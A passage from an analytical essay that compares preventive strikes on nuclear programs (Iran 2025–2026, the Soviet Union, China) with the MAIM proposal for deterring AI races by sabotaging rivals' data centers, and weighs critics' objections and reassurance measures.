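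A plant that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 percent. Natural uranium contains about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 atoms of uranium-235. At 60 percent enrichment, about 67 atoms of uranium-238 remain for every 100 of uranium-235, and at 90 percent about 11 remain.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, a day after the IAEA's board had declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran could have a weapon within months, though American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. The United States joined on June 22 and dropped its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain. It also struck Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30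 people, and attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on June 24.

The strikes did far more physical damage than Stuxnet. According to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, and it saw no remaining way to produce weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. In September the UN Security Council's earlier sanctions on Iran came back into force.

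The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026. The first strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and hit command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The campaign also hit nuclear sites. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) describes keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon as one of President Trump's central aims. It reports that officials and experts thought the strikes had significantly slowed the program but had not eliminated it.

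Iran's retaliation spread the war. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5d* (2026) refers to Iranian attacks on several countries in the region. The IAEA (2026) reported that in May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed backup diesel generators.

Both attacks came during negotiations. Israel struck in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian envoys were due to meet, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) describes talks as under way the day before the February attack. Iran now has less reason to expect that a concession would avert a strike.

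### What the bombing destroyed and what it hid

The June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating at the time. By late 2026 that loss was fairly clear, but it was much less clear what Iran still had. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only one site in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

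The most important unknown is the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025, but cannot establish the stock's present size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Enriched further, that amount could supply up to ten bombs. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 kilograms at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. The uranium is stored in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Ynet reports that American intelligence agencies believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

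Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats have said they think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names another tunnel complex, Pickaxe Mountain, as a place where Iran might rebuild. Satellite images can show vehicles at tunnel entrances but not the activity inside.

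In a February 2026 letter quoted by the IAEA (2026), Iran called normal inspections "legally untenable" while threats against it continued. In November it again cited American threats to bomb its nuclear sites, and it also warned of leaks. Western governments call this stonewalling, but the concern about leaks isn't absurd, since an inspection report could show an attacker which tunnels still matter.

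Iran says it keeps inspectors out because of American threats, but their absence makes it harder to rule out a hidden program. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, that uncertainty could provoke an attack.

Across the three attacks, the cost to the attacker rose sharply, while certainty about the program fell:

| | Stuxnet | June 2025 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large and fast was the feared shift? | A first bomb within a few years | Material for ten bombs, close to weapons grade | The same stock, perhaps movable |
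| How sure was the attacker? | Inspectors counted centrifuges; intentions unclear | Inspectors had tracked the stock; American agencies saw no bomb project | Stock and new plant unverified |
| Would a strike stop it? | A brief delay at most | Wrecked known plants, not the uranium | Slowed the program further |
| What would a strike cost? | Very little | A twelve-day missile war | A regional war |
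| Was a checkable deal available? | Not yet; one followed in 2015 | Talks under way | Talks under way |

### How MAIM is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that sabotaging an advanced AI project would be relatively easy, because attackers can interfere with its data centers, chips or power supply. Their ladder of responses starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that it produces a poor model. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes on data centers. In dire circumstances, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

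Under MAIM, the prospect of sabotage is supposed to provide most of the deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. Writing in September 2025, five months before the second war, they called MAIM a form of preemption (a preventive attack, in the terms used here) and likened it to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts."

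### Would the threat make a state stop?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to halt.

Suppose a program is worth 1 to its owner if it succeeds, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. If successful sabotage also does extra damage D, carrying on is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × D, while giving up is worth 0. With no extra damage, the owner carries on even though the program will probably fail. The owner gives up only if D is above 0.25 or the rivals offer something in return for stopping. The cost of building the program would also discourage the owner, but AI data centers earn some of that back from customers.

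Iran fits this fairly well. Years of sabotage did not persuade it to stop enriching uranium. In 2015 it accepted deep cuts to its enrichment program in return for relief from sanctions, which raised the value of stopping and removed a cost of carrying on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it fails to deter. They argue that small acts of sabotage show a rival that its opponents are alarmed, and that protecting a project against attack takes resources away from research. If the rival hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, others learn something about its intentions. Iran's experience makes that last inference look doubtful. A government that puts its nuclear facilities underground may be planning to build a bomb, but it may also just expect to be attacked, as Iran had good reason to.

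### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training elsewhere. Iran's recovery after 2010 supports their point.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. By that reasonable standard, the record is mixed. Sabotage, sanctions and the threat of Israeli bombing all preceded the 2015 agreement, so pressure may have helped produce a verifiable deal. The far more destructive attacks of 2025 and 2026 had produced no such deal by late 2026 and had ended most inspections. The value of a delay seems to depend on what the parties do with it.

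Preparing sabotage also takes time. Sanger dates the start of the Stuxnet operation to 2006, three years before it did much damage. Hendrycks and Khoja's main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this could reach superintelligence within weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even months would be enough only for a state already inside the project's networks, though they expect intelligence agencies to prepare such access in advance as part of their normal work.

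### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI development has no clear red line. Iran's case offers mixed evidence on whether a clear line matters. In 2012 Netanyahu told the UN that Iran must not accumulate enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for a bomb. Iran kept its stock below the amount analysts took him to mean, partly by converting uranium into a form suited to reactor fuel. It may have had other reasons for doing so, but both countries could at least track the stock through IAEA reports. After 2021 Iran built up a more dangerous stock at 60 percent, and it was openly attacked only when it had enough for several bombs.

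Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. They note that no one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, though nobody knows precisely what the response would be. Inexact lines may be enough to deter a sudden, obvious act, but a company could hand its research to AI one task at a time. MAIM's supporters would also need some substitute for inspectors weighing uranium. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they underestimate how hard it would be to find one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least includes proposals for verifying what rivals are doing. But the bombing of Iran shows that carrying out a threat can destroy the access needed for verification.

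### How far up the ladder?

In Iran the attackers moved from malware to explosions and assassinations, and eventually to bombing. *Against racing to AGI* gives a reason to expect a similar escalation with AI. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage, even in wars between capable states, and a leading AI project could use its own models to find and fix security flaws. If covert methods stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left to use against the project.

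Hendrycks and Khoja think data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, which seems right for now. A centrifuge hall is small and uses little power, so it is much easier to hide than a frontier data center. But AI would be harder to disable in another respect, because it is spread over more sites. Iran had three main enrichment sites, whereas Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that disabling American or Chinese AI would mean hitting hundreds of targets, which neither country could do in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There would be fewer targets if only a few sites could train the most advanced models. Either way, the United States or China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran could not.

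An attack on an AI project would also be harder to justify. Israel could point to a treaty that Iran had signed and to the IAEA board's finding against Iran. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training AI is legal and ordinary, unlike bombing a data center. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what superintelligence could do. A rule agreed in advance would give an attacker a stronger justification than a shift in norms. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, that plan still depends on outsiders being able to spot dangerous progress and interrupt it in time.

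Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that both disperse and harden their projects so they are difficult to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience. If neither side can gain much by striking first, each has less reason to fear an attack. MAIM takes nearly the opposite approach, leaving AI projects exposed so that no one dares to bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one side expected a sudden leap, it could see its rival's hardened data centers much as Israel saw Fordow, and a promise not to attack would be no more secure than the 2015 agreement was.

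## Why the United States did not strike the Soviet and Chinese programs

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all weaker than the states that bombed them. The United States also feared the nuclear programs of two much larger countries, the Soviet Union after 1945 and China in the early 1960s. Some officials wanted to attack these programs, but no president ordered a strike. Many of the government's records are now public, so historians can read the reasons officials gave at the time instead of inferring them from the outcome.

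### A monopoly with few bombs

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to use or threaten force during that time to keep other countries from building them. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic," they would let no country outside their alliances make atomic weapons and would destroy the capacity of any that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that such thinking was surprisingly common inside the American government.

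The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later, none of them assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave its army unable to advance into Western Europe. A smaller attack on the Soviet bomb program alone was hardly possible because American intelligence knew so little about where the plants were.

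Officials also thought they had more time than they did. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build its first bomb, though the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had said three or four. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union had already tested a bomb on August 29, using a design that its spies had taken from the Americans.

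The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, came closest to a checkable deal. It would have established an international agency to control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb from the start. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on the bombs first, and the talks failed.

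### Truman and Eisenhower refuse

The Soviet test made the argument for war more urgent. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly proposed a war "to compel cooperation for peace." Soon afterward Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The Air Force suspended him. Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators."

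Paul Nitze and his colleagues had set out the government's reasons that April in NSC 68, a secret policy paper. They expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to do grave damage to the United States in a surprise attack. They rejected the idea of starting a war before then and recommended a rapid military buildup instead. They judged that American bombing would not force the Soviet government to surrender and that the Soviet army could still take most of Europe and Asia. They added that an American surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans."

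Eisenhower had far more weapons, over 1,000 by the end of 1953. That September he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race might force Americans to ask whether "our duty to future generations" required them to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this violated the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do, after a victory, with a ruined, starving territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In December his advisers rejected preventive war in the policy paper NSC 5440.

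The growth of the American arsenal helps separate the military reasons for restraint from the others. In 1948 the shortage of bombs was enough to rule out a preventive war. By 1954 the shortage was over, but the United States still decided against one. By then, however, the Soviet Union could destroy European cities and probably some American ones, so a war would also have done more harm to the United States and its allies. Moral and political objections made it hard even to propose the idea in public, as Matthews and Anderson found. It is unknown whether those objections would have been enough on their own, because neither president had an attack available that he thought would work without heavy losses.

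Trachtenberg argues that the fear of decline still greatly changed American policy. The United States more than tripled its military spending, developed the hydrogen bomb, and became more willing to risk escalation in Korea once its forces had grown. The strike condition leaves out the option of arming faster. A state losing an AI race could likewise spend more on its own program, and would probably try that before bombing its rival's.

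### China, 1961–1964

By the early 1960s the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered doing about the Chinese program.

In August 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. The Joint Chiefs had already listed ways of putting pressure on China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

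In July 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action against it. The two communist governments were by then quarreling openly, which made Soviet cooperation more plausible. Harriman reported that Khrushchev brushed the subject off. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether aircraft could get 300 to 500 men to Baotou, where American analysts thought China had a plutonium reactor.

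Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council did much to weaken the case for an attack on China's program. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would change little, because China could not use them without inviting its own destruction and would probably keep them to deter attacks and gain prestige. In an April 1964 study, he estimated that bombing the known sites might set the program back four or five years, and he doubted that American intelligence had found every site. He concluded that the danger did not justify great political harm or high military risks.

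On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack themselves. They left open the possibility of striking if war with China broke out for another reason. They also agreed to approach Moscow again, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. It was also a bad time for Johnson to start a war, because he was seven weeks from an election in which he was presenting his opponent as reckless.

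China tested its first bomb on October 16. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which surprised analysts who had expected plutonium. A raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

China's later conduct fit Robert Johnson's forecast better than Kennedy's fears. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It remained a small nuclear power with a few dozen weapons, according to the Hoover Institution's *Learning to Think Nuclearly Again*. In 1969 it fought border clashes with the Soviet Union, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration opposed such an attack and soon began improving relations with China. The Kennedy administration's fear that other countries would follow China proved more accurate, since China's bomb was one of India's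 reasons for developing its own.

China's nuclear restraint may not be permanent. Wieninger (2025) describes a "breakneck" expansion of its arsenal, with three large fields of missile silos that satellite images revealed in 2021. But a strike that delayed China's program by four or five years in the 1960s would hardly have prevented this expansion.

### Does restraint refute the theory?

| | Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | China, 1961–1964 |
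|---|---|---|
| How large and fast was the feared shift? | Large: the end of the monopoly, then 200 Soviet bombs expected by 1954 | Disputed: Kennedy feared a grave danger, Robert Johnson expected little change |
| How sure was the United States? | Sure that a bomb would come, but badly wrong about when | Sure that a test was near, but wrong about the material |
| Would a strike stop it? | Unlikely, since most sites were unknown | A delay of perhaps four or five years |
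| What would a strike cost? | A war for Europe | Blame for an unprovoked attack, and possibly a war with China |
| Was a checkable deal available? | The Baruch Plan failed | China rejected the test ban and Moscow would not help |

Neither case refutes the theory. In the Soviet case the feared shift was large, but k, the cost of a strike, was enormous and q, the chance that a limited strike would work, was low. In the Chinese case k was lower, but Robert Johnson also judged the shift to be small. His estimate differed enough from Kennedy's to decide whether a strike was worthwhile. If a strike had an even chance of working and China's bomb would lower the American chance of winning a war by 0.4, a strike would be worthwhile whenever k was below 0.2. If the bomb would lower that chance by only 0.04, k would have to be below 0.02.

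This support is weaker than it may appear, because nobody measured p, q or k, and anyone can explain a decision not to attack afterward by supposing that k was high. The documents help because officials wrote down their estimates of the costs and benefits before they knew what would happen. They also recorded moral objections, which the theory covers only by counting them as part of k.

### Two nuclear-armed AI rivals

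An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI project would be dangerous from the start because both countries have nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), written for RAND, examined three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

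In his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes a paper that uses four variables to assess the risk of preventive attack (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*): the nature of the expected power shift, the effectiveness of the possible preventive actions, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The first three correspond to questions already asked about the nuclear cases. The fourth matters because leaders who expect war anyway have less reason to avoid one now. Many of the Americans who favored attacking the Soviet Union thought war was inevitable. By contrast, the diplomat George Kennan, who devised the policy of containment, thought patient pressure could outlast Soviet power.

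A state that already has AGI would be the more likely attacker because it knows what its AGI can do, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's project has to act on a forecast. The leader might also be able to use its AGI to plan a more effective attack or defend itself against retaliation.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, which counts somewhat against the finding, though the comparison is loose. The United States had few bombs, while the owner of an AGI could run many copies as soon as it had enough chips. But China has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked before 1949. An American attack on China to preserve an AGI monopoly would therefore be more dangerous than one on the Soviet Union in 1948, unless AGI could disarm China, which Fearon doubts.

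A monopoly holder may also misjudge how long it has left. In 1949 the CIA's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb was off by almost four years, even though the program needed large industrial plants. An AI developer could catch up by stealing a trained model, which would give outsiders even less warning.

### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project. Its leaders might choose to be a "fast follower," letting the United States reach AGI first, learning what they could through espionage, and expecting to put the technology to better use. An attack would then harm the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private company. The Soviet Union gained similarly by copying the American bomb.

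Following fast is attractive only to a state that expects to stay close behind the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first state with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Role-playing exercises are limited evidence about real leaders, but the disagreement resembles the one between Kennedy and Robert Johnson. In both cases, people recommended different responses to the same event because they disagreed about how much difference it would make.

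Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that leaders would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the program, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. The first reason is weaker now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss AI when they meet.

Even so, Rendall and colleagues think leaders might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They consider this especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy accepted a serious risk of war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They also worry that an AI race could help turn a crisis into a war in Taiwan, which makes a large share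 of the world's advanced chips.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that a president will sometimes run such a risk. Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, chose a blockade over an air strike, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey in trade. The crisis is an imperfect guide to AI because a government worried about a rival's AI might have no comparable photographs and no obvious trade to offer.

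### Planning to strike Chinese data centers

Some American analysts now want the government to study an attack in advance. Jacob Stokes is a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends a scenario exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to block a Chinese AGI. If a surprise breakthrough put China ahead, he thinks the government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on data centers before China's AGI was complete.

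Stokes warns that striking would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, in a passage quoted by the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Headlines such as *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) nevertheless made his argument sound like a call for war. He also doubts that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If China built AGI first, he also recommends that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology, which would be much safer than bombing.

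In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and a strike on mainland China, which does, would be a much larger step.

In 1963 and 1964, detailed study of China's nuclear program helped persuade American officials that a strike would achieve little, so studying an attack does not necessarily make one more likely. An honest exercise on AI might lead officials to a similar conclusion. But the American officials did their work in secret. If China learned of an exercise that studied attacks on its data centers, it could reasonably treat the exercise as preparation for an attack and hide or disperse its most advanced projects.

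### Reassuring a rival

A leader could lower the risk of an attack by giving its rival less to fear. Patell and Guest divide these measures into costly signals and what they call foreclosure guarantees. A costly signal is an action that a state with aggressive plans would lose too much by taking. For instance, the United States could publicly promise never to use AI against another country's survival, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might no longer be able to impose a punishment.

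A foreclosure guarantee would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to crush a rival, even if it later wanted to. It addresses the commitment problem more directly because it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. It is also harder to provide, and some proposals rely on technology that does not yet exist.

One of Patell and Guest's nearer-term ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Developers can quickly rewrite a spec, so China would need a way to check that the models in use followed it. Patell and Guest also suggest hardware mechanisms that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities.

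China may also have to decide whose promises to rely on. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. If that view is widespread, a promise from the US government would have to cover what private companies build. China would also be less likely to be reassured by Mueller's suggestion that the US government might not control a private company's AGI.

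Mueller warns that some measures for preventing an attack undermine others. For example, a country can't make its data centers as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. He favors steps that avoid this conflict, such as removing obvious weak points and better identifying who is behind a covert attack. He also wants the leading country to stop exaggerating AGI's military potential, but notes that the government has little influence compared with companies that benefit from the excitement.

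Rewards are another possibility. Mueller thinks they work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, as the benefits of a technology exchange could. Such an exchange would conflict with Stokes's advice to keep American technology from helping China's AI development, though Stokes also recommends talks with China. An offer to share the benefits later would have the same problem as the Baruch Plan, because China would have to accept American superiority now in return for a promise.

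The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said after a November meeting in Shenzhen that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," but gave no details.

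An incident channel could help when a large training run fails and its owner suspects sabotage. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, served a similar purpose. It let each government explain itself quickly, but gave neither a way to check whether the other was telling the truth.
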